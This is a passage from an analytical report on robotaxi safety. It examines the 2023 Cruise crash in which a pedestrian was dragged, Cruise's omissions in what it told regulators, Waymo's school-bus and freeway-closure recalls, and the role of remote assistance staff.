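This is about 0.53 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to act, the car travels 1.65 metres before it starts to slow. It then has 4.9 metres left and needs to brake at about 6.9 m/s², or 0.70 g. Good tyres on a dry road can usually provide that.

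Exponent reached much the same result. It found that the robotaxi would have avoided hitting her if the software had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, even allowing for the delay in the brakes. Elsewhere, Exponent assumes that a car at about this speed takes 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop, which also implies braking at about 0.7 g.

However, she landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before contact, so software that reacted only to her arrival there would have had to respond with no delay to avoid her, which no computer can be expected to do. Braking at 0.7 g from 0.4 seconds after she landed would still have reduced the impact speed to about 11 mph and the energy to roughly a third. The software actually sent its command 0.53 seconds after she landed, and the car had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her.

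The best opportunity to stop came earlier. If the robotaxi had begun braking one second after the Nissan hit the pedestrian, it would have had about 15 metres to stop, which takes only moderate braking of about 0.2 g.

Exponent states in its summary that the second collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the first one, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, so by Exponent's own calculation the software had 2.1 seconds to start braking. The software was already tracking both the Nissan and the pedestrian, and 2.1 seconds is a long time for a computer.

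Exponent's claim about human drivers is better supported. It estimates that people take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so only the quickest would have braked within 2.1 seconds of the first collision. Koopman objects to the comparison because companies promote robotaxis partly by saying they see more and react faster than people, which makes slow human reactions a poor excuse for a slow robotaxi.

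### Why the car moved again

After the car hit her, its collision detection system compared sensor readings with a threshold to decide whether a collision had occurred. It then estimated how severe the collision was, partly from the type of object and the side of the car that had been hit, and chose a way of stopping. This description suggests hand-written rules, but redactions hide the details, and Cruise may have used a neural network for some of the system.

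The system treated anything that wasn't a motor vehicle or another large object as a possible pedestrian or cyclist, so it could respond as if it had hit a person without recognising the woman as one. But it misjudged her position and classified the frontal impact as a side impact. According to Exponent, the body of the car blocked most of the lidar's view of her just before impact, leaving only one raised leg visible, bent towards the next lane.

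The car would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but for a side impact it looked for a place to stop in the outermost lane. Although it was already in that lane, the software didn't accept the position because Cruise's map had the lane's edge in the wrong place. With a correct map, the car would apparently have stayed where it was.

Even without the two errors, the rule was questionable. A person hit by the side of a car can fall in front of its rear wheels, so software that has to assume it hit a person needs more information than the direction of impact before it moves the car.

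The robotaxi stood still for only 0.05 seconds. Remote staff connected to it within about 5 seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. One later recalled being able to "see and hear the bumps".

Several other signs that somebody was under the car didn't affect its decision to move. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but didn't classify or track them. At 3.8 seconds, the traction control system recorded an event because her body was resisting the car's movement. As with the delivery van's open door in the first section, this information didn't reach the part of the system that needed it. An end-to-end network could in principle combine such signs, but only if its training had included something like a person under the car.

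A system for detecting mechanical faults finally stopped the car. One rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and at 5.8 seconds the difference was large enough to trigger a degraded state that required the car to stop. Exponent calls this an "immediate stop", but Koopman notes that the car took another three seconds to stop, which better fits Cruise's definition of a gradual stop. The monitor responded to the wheel's rotation without any indication that a person was involved. If it hadn't triggered, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet or a full block in search of a place to stop.

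The car pulled over to try to reach a minimal risk condition. It had already stopped, but it moved because its software rated another position as better. It stopped again with a wheel resting on the pedestrian's leg. This final position could still count as a minimal risk condition because the car was stable and stopped.

The crash doesn't clearly favor either learned or hand-written driving software. The part that was certainly learned correctly predicted where the woman would walk. The pullover, which caused the dragging, probably came from hand-written rules acting on a wrong position and a wrong map. Exponent found no broken sensors, computers or mechanical parts that could have contributed, so the car's behavior resulted from its design.

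### Was the crash foreseeable?

Cruise regarded the crash as a freak event and blamed a hit-and-run driver. Kyle Vogt, its chief executive, called it an "edge case" the next day. Engineers had asked whether to ground the fleet until they could make the cars better at detecting people very close to or underneath them. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it, citing the fleet's overall safety record. Exponent wrote that reasonable human drivers would struggle to react to a pedestrian thrown into their lane.

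Koopman agrees that the Nissan's driver set off the crash, but argues that robotaxis must handle other people's mistakes because these are a normal part of traffic. Engineers can foresee that a collision in the next lane may send somebody into the robotaxi's lane, and that a person who has just been hit by a car may be under it.

Cruise's own estimate supports Koopman on this. After three weeks of reviewing driving data and running simulations, the company concluded that its collision detection software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles (*Equipment Recall Report*, 2023). That is rare for one car, but over the distance in Waymo's comparison with human drivers, the defect would have caused about 3 to 27 such collisions. Waymo had three serious crashes from all causes over that distance.

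The estimate is rough because it is based on only one real event. Cruise cars had driven a little over 5 million miles, and one event in that distance is statistically compatible with rates from one per million miles to one per 200 million. Any rate in this range would still matter to a large fleet.

NHTSA had also opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around people in the road, after two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks. These reports may point to a wider problem, but they are weak evidence of how often the cars drove too close to people, because there were so few cases and the October crash may be among them.

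Exponent and Koopman disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly discuss different moments. Exponent, Cruise's consultant, argues that the first impact was unforeseeable. But it concedes that, when the car moved again, an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and "would not have continued driving without further investigating". Koopman's criticism of the dragging is therefore his strongest, and Exponent largely accepts it.

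### The recall

Cruise recalled all 950 copies of its driverless software that contained the collision detection system. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) gives production dates from October 2021 to October 2023, so versions with the defect had been in use for up to two years. The report describes the defect as an unwanted pullover after a collision, which could happen when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path.

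Cruise wrote that, with its new software, the car would have stayed still after the collision on 2 October. The recall covered only what the car did after a collision. Cruise didn't claim that the new software would detect a person underneath, slow down after a crash in the next lane, or brake earlier. Staying still is the most important of these behaviors for someone already under the car, but the car would still have run the woman over.

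There is also little evidence of how well the fix worked. Cruise installed it on test cars with safety drivers and promised to install it on the driverless fleet before resuming service. The driverless service never resumed, so Cruise could not test the fix over the tens of millions of miles that a defect this rare would require.

### What Cruise left out

By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Staff preparing to brief NHTSA called the dragging the "biggest issue". For their meetings with NHTSA and California's DMV, they planned to play a 45-second video and answer questions. The internet connection kept failing, so the officials may never have seen the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it in the meetings.

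Some Cruise staff recalled telling the DMV that the car had gone to a minimal risk condition. This was technically accurate, but it gave officials no reason to suspect that someone had been under the car. Cruise also kept telling reporters that the car had stopped completely right after the impact, even hours after senior managers had learned that it hadn't. Its first two written reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging.

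Quinn Emanuel, which worked for Cruise and its owner General Motors, blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, and found no proof that anyone had intended to mislead regulators. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because of the omission and partly because it considered the cars unsafe. Vogt resigned in November, and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce in December.

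In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to California's utilities commission, which it had first offered $75,000. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

The omission also matters for measuring safety, because the federal crash reports discussed earlier depend on companies to describe their own crashes. An analyst who relied on Cruise's first two reports would have recorded that a robotaxi braked hard and hit a pedestrian whom another driver had thrown into its path. The analyst would have missed the worst thing the software did, which was to drive on after the collision and drag the pedestrian.

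### What a car has to know before it moves

After a collision, a driverless car has to establish what it hit, where that person or object is now, and whether moving would do more harm. With no driver to get out and look, it has to rely on its sensors, its record of the previous few seconds, and remote staff.

Cruise's software sensibly assumed that an unidentified object might be a person. Locating the object is harder, because sensors on the roof and sides have blind spots close to the car and usually can't see beneath it. Engineers could add cameras or other sensors lower down, though mud and damage from the collision could disable them. They could also have the software treat uneven wheel movement after a collision as a sign of either a trapped person or a mechanical fault.

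A simpler safeguard is to keep track of people near the car. If someone was close to it just before the impact and the sensors haven't seen them move away, the software can treat them as still there. This rule wouldn't require their exact position. In the Cruise crash, the software wrongly located the woman at the side of the car, but even that position was reason enough not to drive off.

Whether a car should move after a collision depends on the risks of moving and of staying still. Suppose that waiting a minute in a traffic lane has a 1 in 10,000 chance (an invented figure) of causing a second crash as harmful as a dragging. Moving at once is then safer only if the chance that somebody is under the car is below 1 in 10,000. Right after a car has hit something that may be a person, that chance is surely much higher. After two cars scrape each other on a freeway, it may be below 1 in 10,000,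 and a stationary car there is in more danger of being hit from behind.

Koopman recommends that a car locate every nearby pedestrian and cyclist, including anyone underneath it, before it moves, and that it wait briefly for remote staff. Cruise's staff connected within about 5 seconds, so a short wait would have delayed other traffic very little. Koopman suspects that criticism of robotaxis for blocking streets may have encouraged Cruise to have its cars clear the lane quickly. If so, the effort to avoid blocking streets contributed to a rarer and much worse failure.

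NHTSA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023), the agency's letter acknowledging the recall, adds that further movement can cause another crash. A car that has just lost track of its surroundings is less able to determine whether moving is safe.

### Two later Waymo cases

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said its car detected the child as soon as they came into view and braked from about 17 mph to below 6 mph before contact. The child suffered minor injuries.

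According to Waymo, the child got up at once and walked to the pavement, and the company called the emergency services. The car stayed where it was, then moved to the side of the road and waited until police let it leave. Moving was reasonable because the child was visibly clear of the car. In its account, Waymo doesn't say whether the software or a person decided to move the car, so the incident isn't strong evidence that the software can handle the harder case of a person who disappears from view. In the Cruise crash, a bystander called the emergency services, and there is no indication that the company did.

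Waymo also said that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a street beside a school, where children were present and vehicles were double-parked. That question resembles Koopman's complaint about Cruise's acceleration. Hard braking from 17 mph may have been an excellent response to a child who suddenly appeared, but a careful driver might already have been going more slowly.

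The other case involved no earlier collision. On 27 October 2025, a Waymo car in San Francisco's Mission District killed KitKat, a cat that lived in a corner shop. Waymo said the cat had darted under the car as the car was pulling away. Security-camera video later showed a woman crouching beside the stationary car, trying to coax the cat out from under it, before the car drove off.

This case shows that a car can fail to account for something underneath it even when no impact has damaged its sensors or confused its tracking. It doesn't show that the car would have driven over a trapped pedestrian, because a cat is smaller than a person and harder to detect. A human driver who saw a stranger crouching by the wheels would probably have waited to find out why, and the software could have used the same cue without detecting the cat.

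### Rules for driving after a crash

California law requires a driver in a crash that injures someone to stop immediately at the scene, and police cited the Nissan's driver for failing to do so. If the crash only damages property, the driver must stop at the nearest place that won't block traffic or endanger others. Cruise's software similarly distinguished serious collisions from minor ones, but it did so partly by which side of the car was hit.

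These laws assume that a driver can usually tell whether somebody is hurt. They don't specify what a driverless car must check before it moves. In voluntary guidance from 2017, the federal government asked developers to plan how a car will return to a safe state after a crash. It suggested measures such as cutting power to the wheels and moving the car off the road. Cutting power would have prevented the dragging on 2 October 2023, but Cruise's car tried to move off the road. Under the guidance, developers have to work out which measure suits a particular crash.

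The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles require a vehicle to aim to stop and reach a minimal risk condition after an accident. It can't resume normal operation until its own checks or a human operator confirms that it is safe to operate.

Even this rule might not have prevented the dragging. Cruise's car was pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition, not resuming its journey, and a check for faulty equipment would have found nothing wrong before it moved. To prevent dragging, a rule would have to keep the car still after any impact that might involve a person, until the software or remote staff had accounted for that person. It would also need an exception for dangers such as fire or fast traffic, and engineers would again have to decide when the exception applies.

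## Software fixes that did not hold: school buses and freeway closures

Cruise closed its robotaxi service before it could show that its new collision software worked without a driver on board. Waymo's cars kept driving after two recent fixes, one meant to stop them from passing stopped school buses and the other to keep them out of closed stretches of freeway, but both kinds of incident happened again.

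### How a fix works in each design

If a car with a hand-written planner wrongly drives past a stopped school bus, an engineer can find the condition that let the car go and change it, for example by adding "stay stopped while the stop arm is out". The engineer can test this change on its own, and the rest of the code stays as it was. The new rule may still conflict with an old one. If another rule requires the car to get out of the way of buses, somebody has to decide which rule takes priority when the school bus seems to be waiting for the car to move.

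A learned planner has no such line to edit. Engineers add examples of the right behaviour, or penalise the wrong behaviour in simulation, and train the network again. For example, a tiny network might add 3 points if the lane beside a stopped bus is clear, subtract 2 if the vehicle is a bus, and pass if the total is above zero. It would pass every stopped bus when the lane is clear. Training on more school buses might change the −2 to −4, and the car would then wait for school buses but also sit behind every city bus at a stop. A separate weight for the stop arm would work better, but training will tend to produce one only if the examples include both buses the car should pass and buses it shouldn't. Retraining can also cause the forgetting described earlier.

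In a hybrid system, engineers can add a written check that rejects any path past a school bus with its stop arm out, without changing the network. The check is quick to add and easy to read, but it works only if perception detects the arm correctly. Waymo has both a network and a validation layer, so it could have used either kind of fix in the cases below, but it hasn't said which.

### What regression tests miss

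Developers keep a library of past situations to catch regressions, in which a new version fails at something an older one did correctly. After a car passes a school bus illegally, they rebuild the scene in a simulator, write down what the car should have done, and test every later version on that scene before release.

The next bus will be in a slightly different place from those in past incidents. Five directions of approach, four road layouts, four arrangements of other traffic and three stages of the bus's lights and arm make 240 combinations, without counting differences in weather or the presence of children. A library built from 20 real incidents covers at most 20 of them.

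Engineers can vary the scenes at random and still miss rare triggers. If the software fails in one encounter per 1,000, a test of 500 random variations has a 61% chance of containing no failures. With 3,000 variations, the chance drops to 5% if the simulator varies the scenes the way real streets do.

### The school-bus recall

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were then covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

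The Austin school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

In the recall filing that NHTSA published, Waymo traced the problem to a regression in its software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The software had long included features that keep the car from blocking "priority vehicles", which for Waymo include public buses and school buses. The new release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that change, these features sometimes made a car that had stopped for a school bus drive on, because the software classified it as blocking the bus.

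The change in prediction led to a bad decision through an older planning feature. The new predictions may have been more accurate on average, and if so, a test of prediction alone would have shown an improvement. Two pieces of written code can interact in the same way, although people usually associate this kind of side effect with retraining. Waymo doesn't specify in the filing whether the changed part was a neural network, but its published design uses one for prediction.

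Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while looking into a rise in the rate of these events. They released the fix outside the normal schedule and installed it between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for the bus. On 10 December, Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 related traffic citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

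### Violations after the fix

The first complaints did not establish that the fix had failed. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a lawyer for the Austin district, who wrote that five violations came after Waymo's 5 November letter offering reassurance about its updates. But the rollout began only that day, so some of the five may have involved cars still running the old software.

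That can't explain another violation on 1 December, which CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* reports. Waymo's view at the time, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), was that the updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers do. The district wanted Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could be sure the cars would obey the law.

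The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate vehicles, is also looking into the Austin incidents. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident on the morning of 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students, but it moved off after the remote assistant wrongly answered "no", as mentioned earlier. It and five ordinary passenger vehicles passed the bus. Austin reported another incident two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB hasn't yet determined a probable cause.

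On this account, the car left because of the wrong answer, not because its software had determined that it was in the bus's way. The November fix addressed a different cause of the same violation, so it could have worked as intended and still not prevented this incident. The children on the bus faced the same danger either way, but the incident would not show that the old fault had returned.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier remedy was adequate. It did so because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny, adds that the agency keeps the incident total confidential and lists only eight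 citations from the Austin district. A query can lead to another recall, but it isn't a finding that the fix failed.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is fairly good evidence of improvement, at least where violations are monitored. The bus in the January incident carried cameras that record passing vehicles, so Austin would probably have noticed continued violations. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars received 12 citations in about seven weeks. At that rate, they would have received more than 30 in the 20 or so school weeks between April and early November 2026, so receiving none is very unlikely to be luck. However, Waymo may have achieved some of this by keeping cars away from schools at busy times. And if the citations stopped only in March, changes made after the November 2025 fix probably helped more than the fix itself.

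### Closed freeways, twice

Waymo's robotaxis began using freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. The table lists the known cases of robotaxis entering closed ramps and lanes, taken from Waymo's filing for its first freeway recall and Rivers's summary of the second.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Incidents | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | Car drove past ramp closure signs |
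| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | Cars drove past ramp closure signs |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Cars drove between cones into a closed lane |
| 1 October to 6 November | Includes US 101 near Burlingame | 8 | Cars entered closed lanes |
| 9 November | Not given | 3 | Cars entered closed lanes |

After the April incidents, in which cars in Phoenix missed signs on ramps, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced what it called operational mitigations, including better awareness of closures. The cars were back on freeways within a month, and seven of them in the Bay Area then entered closed lanes by driving between cones from the next lane. Elliot Slade, who rode through a construction zone in a Waymo that May, told CBS News that he remembered signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up.

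Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on a recall of 3,871 vehicles on 8 June. In its first recall filing, which NHTSA published on 17 June, it promised only unspecified improvements. The amended filing of 2 July lists the main changes. The new software recognises freeway construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car down when it may be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. The recall covers software dating back to March 2022, so this looks like an old weakness that freeway service exposed rather than a regression like the school-bus defect.

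All the cars had the update by 29 June. Waymo says its cars first returned to freeways on 25 June, but Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return as news on 29 July. Talk 650 KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) also describes a pause of two months. The earliest trips may have been few or without passengers. In September, Waymo added freeway service in Austin.

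The incursions resumed on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered the same active closure on US 101. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass the police traffic break on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". It pointed out that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for the ones in May. The ban remains until Waymo proves that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

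Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*). The company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*) and continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. It filed the second freeway recall on 19 November, for 4,488 vehicles, and said that the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries. At the end of November, Rivers wrote that Waymo still had no software remedy, so the cars are staying off freeways for now.

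TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* argues against treating these situations as exotic, since roadworks are a daily feature of American freeways. That is a fair point, because although a given car may drive a long way between closures, a company can hardly claim they were unforeseeable.

### Avoiding one hazard by driving into another

In the June filing, Waymo attributed the incursions to failing to recognise the construction zone "and/or" "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". It attributed the Phoenix cases to the recognition failure. For the seven Bay Area cars, it cited both causes without saying how many cars each applied to.

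A car can make the second mistake even if it perceives everything correctly. Suppose it is driving beside a coned-off lane that looks empty, and a lorry ahead starts to drift towards the car. A hand-written planner might estimate a 5% chance of a collision if the car brakes and stays in its lane, multiply that by a collision penalty of 1,000 points, and get 50. If the penalty for crossing the cones is 30 points (all these numbers are invented), the car crosses them. Engineers could raise the crossing penalty to 60, but the car would still cross if the estimated chance of a collision were 10%, because the penalty for staying would then be 100. Forbidding crossing altogether would cause the same problem as the earlier ban on leaving the road, which kept a car in the path of an oncoming one.

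Learned planners face the same conflict. In reinforcement learning, somebody has to choose the numbers that set the trade-off in the reward. In imitation learning, the trade-off comes from the recorded drivers. They often move into empty space to avoid trouble, but seldom when the space is behind a row of cones, so the network may learn the habit without the exception. Examples of closures would help it learn the exception, but they wouldn't settle how much risk a car should accept in its own lane to stay out of a place where people are working on foot.

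The school-bus defect was also a conflict of this sort. Not blocking a bus and staying stopped for one are both sensible goals, but the software wrongly put the first ahead of the second. In each case, Waymo's remedy included changing which goal takes priority, which can cause the opposite mistake. For example, a car that never moves while a stop arm is out could delay an ambulance.

Slowing down when the car might be in a construction zone makes choosing the wrong lane less dangerous. If this change worked, the November incursions may have been less dangerous than those in May, even if they were just as frequent. Outsiders can't check this without knowing the cars' speeds.

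### Did the fixes fail, or did the fleet grow?

These records could mean that the fixes didn't work, or that they made failures rarer per encounter while the cars met many more buses and closures. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports an example of the second pattern. Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added cars, but the newspaper's own analysis found that the crash rate per million miles was falling.

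The fact that "a majority" of the school bus incidents came after the fix is weaker evidence against it than it sounds, because the period after the fix was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished installing the fix, and about 35 school weeks passed between the fix and NHTSA's query. If the agency counted 40 incidents before and 60 after (invented figures), the weekly average would have fallen from 4.4 to 1.7. Waymo's cars were also driving more. The company's mileage totals for July 2025 and June 2026 imply an average of about 3.4 million miles a week, compared with two million in October 2025.

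But NHTSA's count may not run up to November 2026. If it stopped at the end of January, it would cover only about eight school weeks after the fix, and the same 60 incidents would mean the weekly number rose to 7.5. People were also watching Waymo's cars more closely by then, so they probably noticed a larger share of the violations.

The argument that mileage growth hid an improvement is harder to make for freeways. Waymo lists 13 incursions in the roughly 27 weeks between the start of freeway service and the May pause, or 0.48 a week. The second recall lists 11 in the 20 weeks from 25 June to 9 November, or 0.56 a week. Weekly freeway mileage would have had to grow by about 17% for the rate per mile to stay level, and to more than double for it to halve. Waymo doesn't publish this mileage, but its fleet grew and it added freeways in Miami and Austin, so a modest improvement is possible.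 A large one seems unlikely, though the comparison is rough because the counts are small and several cars sometimes entered the same closure.

The timing is also odd, because all 11 later incidents date from October and November. If the list is complete, Waymo's cars went three months without an incursion and then had 11 in six weeks. A later release may have undone part of the June fix. The new service in Austin or a busy season for roadworks could also explain some of the pattern, or the list may only cover incidents from October onward.

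To determine whether the software fixes worked for school buses, investigators would need to know how often cars running each version met a bus with its signals on, and how many of those buses they passed illegally. For freeways, they would need the miles driven and closures encountered for each version, with entries into closed sections counted both per closure and per car. They would also need the cause of each failure, to tell a returning fault from a new one, such as the remote worker's wrong answer in January.

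Waymo probably has much of this information. Its engineers noticed that the rate of school-bus violations had risen, and its safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall. The company would need about 3,000 encounters with each version to detect a fall from one failure in 200 encounters to one in 1,000. If each of 3,000 cars met one such bus in a school week (another invented figure), this would take a week for each version. California's new reports should give outsiders the mileage, but not the number of buses or closures that the cars met.

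## Remote staff and supervising drivers

When self-driving software can't handle a rare situation, a person often has to. That person is the driver in a Level 2 car, or a remote worker in a distant office if the car is driverless. Companies had published little about these remote workers until February 2026, when Senator Edward Markey sent seven developers questions about them.

### How a car gets help

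The vehicle normally starts the exchange by sending a request. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, gives an unusual road closure as an example of what prompts one. According to Waymo's reply to Markey, the company's cars send a request when a situation is ambiguous, sometimes even if the software is confident enough to proceed. Nobody at Waymo continuously watches a particular car. Each request goes to an available worker certified for that type of question, who usually handles it in seconds.

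Waymo's letter doesn't describe what the worker sees, but Motional and Zoox explain more about their own systems. Motional's staff get the views from the car's outside cameras and sensors, along with its proposed plan, which they can approve or replace. Zoox's staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can see its planned actions. A display like this has the same blind spots as the car. If a lorry hides a pedestrian from the cameras, the worker can't see him either, so the worker mainly adds a better understanding of what is visible.

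Some of the questions Waymo's cars send to remote staff are simple, such as whether the cabin is clean. Others require the worker to suggest a path around an obstacle, and the car can reject the suggestion. In one example, the car waited before following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone answers.

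Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that resembles it. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained worker can prompt it to move a short distance to get out of the lane, at 2 mph and with the steering at fixed angles. As of February, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

Waymo has a specialist team in the United States that deals with collisions, police and towing. The company writes in its letter that its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not a worker has confirmed it. Pulling over can be dangerous when a person is under the car, as the Cruise dragging showed, and Waymo doesn't explain in the letter how its cars rule this out. The NTSB reports that after the Santa Monica crash, in which a Waymo car hit a child, a remote worker called 911 and later directed the car to the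 kerb.

All seven companies refused to say how often their staff intervene, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Motional did say that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, a drop it credits to better lane changing and avoidance.

Motional's figure is a share of interactions, not a rate, so it could reflect a large drop in the need for help or no drop at all. Suppose there were once 100 interactions per 10,000 miles, 90 of them about obstacles. If the other ten stayed constant, the total has fallen to about 11. If the total is still 100, the other kinds have risen from 10 to 94, and the cars need help just as often but in different situations.

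### The wrong answer about a school bus

A remote worker can introduce an error, as happened in the school-bus incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. According to the NTSB, the bus was picking up students on a road with a 35 mph limit, in clear weather and daylight. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The Waymo car, coming the other way, had already stopped when three human drivers went past the bus.

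The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth driver passed the bus before a worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past while the stop arms were still out, and a driver behind it did the same.

The car's first response was correct, and it would have obeyed the law if it had kept waiting. But its software was uncertain and referred the decision to a remote worker, who probably had only the car's view of the bus. The NTSB hasn't said what the worker could see or why the answer was wrong. The three vehicles that passed first were in the lane between the car and the bus, so traffic may have blocked the view at times. The worker may also have misread a clear picture or answered too quickly. Waymo assesses its staff on both speed and accuracy.

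Markey's office asks whether the worker held a US driving licence and whether the connection was slow. Neither seems a likely explanation. About half of Waymo's remote staff are in the Philippines, but this worker was in Michigan. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres, far shorter than the time a stop arm stays out.

Markey's office has a stronger case when it doubts the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors, as one did with the cyclist. Checking the answer to a factual question is much harder, because the car sends the question only when its software is uncertain of the answer.

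How far the car should trust the answer depends on what it believed before. Suppose it thought there was a 60% chance that the signals were active, and workers are wrong once in 100 answers (both figures are invented). After a "no", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.6 × 0.01) / (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.99) ≈ 1.5%

If the car had been 99% sure that the signals were active, the same "no" would still leave a 50% chance that they were, and the car should clearly stay where it is. Even a 1.5% chance may be too high when children are crossing and waiting takes less than a minute. Engineers could have the car ask a second worker before it passes any bus that might be loading, though this would mean more requests.

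Waymo emphasises that its staff advise its cars and don't drive them. Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the important question is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. The Austin incident supports him, since it took both the worker's wrong answer and the car's acceptance of it to send the car past the bus.

### Crashes with a remote driver

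Tesla allows remote driving, which it describes in its letter to Markey as a last resort for moving a car that is stuck in a bad position. A worker can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can't drive it faster than 10 mph.

By September 2026, Tesla had reported five robotaxi crashes that happened while a remote worker was driving. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes the first three, and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* adds two from August.

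| Date | City | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | Metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | Construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | Hidden tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026 | Dallas | Parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | Dumpster | 1 mph |

Engadget reports that in the first two cases, the car had a safety monitor but no passengers. In July 2025, the monitor asked for help because the car wouldn't go forward, and the remote worker accelerated, turned left and drove the car into the fence. Tesla reported only property damage in the three most recent crashes.

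Companies file these reports only after crashes, so every remote intervention in them ended in a collision, as Electrek points out. Five crashes would be a poor record over 500 remote drives but might be quite a good one over 50,000. Tesla doesn't publish the number of drives, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate.

Remote drivers also get the hardest manoeuvres. The Houston car was at a dead end, the Dallas car was between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV, and the August car in Austin was in an alley between a utility pole and the dumpster. These manoeuvres might be awkward even for someone at the scene, and a remote driver has to judge the gaps from camera images that arrive late. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 9 mph, a car travels about 1.2 metres in that time. Tesla gave no figure for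 its own delay.

In these cases, the software failed to proceed, and the person who took over failed to steer correctly. Low speed limits the harm, so the result is probably better than leaving the car blocking a fire engine.

### How many workers a fleet needs

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which together drove over four million miles a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Whether 70 is enough depends on how often the cars need an answer, which Waymo does not disclose. A worked example therefore has to assume that rate and several other figures.

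| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet | 3,000 cars | Waymo |
| Staff on duty | 70 | Waymo |
| Cars on the road at once | 1,500 | Assumed |
| Requests for which a car stops and waits | 1 per hour of driving | Assumed |
| Time to handle a request | 1 minute | Assumed |
| Share of cars in the city with the emergency | 40% | Assumed |

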